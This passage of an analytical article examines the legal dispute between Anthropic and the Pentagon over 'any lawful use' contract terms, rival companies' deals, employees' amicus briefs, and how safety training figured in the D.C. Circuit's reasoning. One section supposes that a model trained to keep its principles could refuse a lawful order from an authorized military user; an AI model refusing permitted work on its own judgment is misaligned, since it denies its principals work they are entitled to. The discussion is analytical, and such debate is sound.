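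Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed little about actual plans. WFMD reported that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon planned to do. But Anthropic could not count on later officials having the same intentions, and Hegseth objected to letting a supplier set any limit beyond the law.

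### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI contract. If officials followed it, OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted "any lawful use" language in any contracts they signed afterwards. Lin's ruling does not describe those contracts, so we can't tell from it whether any of the companies obtained exceptions.

More is known about OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal as Anthropic was losing its own. OpenAI kept control of its safeguards under that deal. In a memorandum to his staff, later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost.

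A company can sign an "any lawful use" clause and still train its model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic did nearly the reverse with Claude Gov, training it to refuse less while forbidding two uses by contract. The clause alone is therefore weak evidence of how a rival's model will behave.

OpenAI has little protection under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, because a refusal built into one of its models could deny the department a function just as one of Claude's could. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A rival that accepts the clause now may do so because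 it agrees with the department or because it wants to avoid the treatment Anthropic received.

### The employees' brief

Some employees of rival companies supported Anthropic. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". According to the docket published by Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in the D.C. case on 13 March.

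They argue that if the government can punish a company for saying that its model is unfit for some use, experts elsewhere have a reason to keep quiet about the faults of their own models. The department would then lose warnings it needs about whether its systems work. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic was right about weapons or surveillance.

The signers worked for companies that were selling to the department and stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. That makes their support more impressive than a statement from Anthropic's own staff, who often hold shares in Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so the dispute was not simply between soldiers and technologists.

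### Safety training as a source of distrust

Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning directly concerns safety research. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had explained this training in evidence. The majority considered training one of the ways Anthropic controlled what Claude would do for the department.

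Alignment researchers usually count it as a success when a model keeps to its principles under pressure from a user. A military customer may reasonably see the same behavior as a loss of control, because the model could refuse a lawful order. A company that wants military business therefore has a reason to study how to make models obey authorized users, and less reason to study how to make them resist misuse by those users. Neither ruling contains evidence that Anthropic or any other company has changed its research in this way.

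The case is better evidence about companies. Anthropic refused a military customer and kept growing, but it had a very large civilian business and, from late March, a court order protecting it from the broadest ban. A smaller company, or one that depended mainly on defense contracts, would have found the same refusal much harder.

The case reveals very little about individual researchers. The 38 employees predicted a chilling effect, but Lin's ruling identifies no one who abandoned a project, withheld a result or changed jobs because of the ban. Most of Anthropic's evidence came from its executives. The department was also trying to control the use of a finished model, and there is no sign that it commissioned or suppressed a safety study.

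A researcher at Anthropic might feel safer reporting a model's faults after seeing the company take such a risk to keep its limits on how its models are used. At a rival company, a researcher might hesitate to publish a finding that their employer's model misidentifies targets. Better evidence would have to come from researchers, such as an account of a manager rejecting a project after February 2026 for fear of losing military business.
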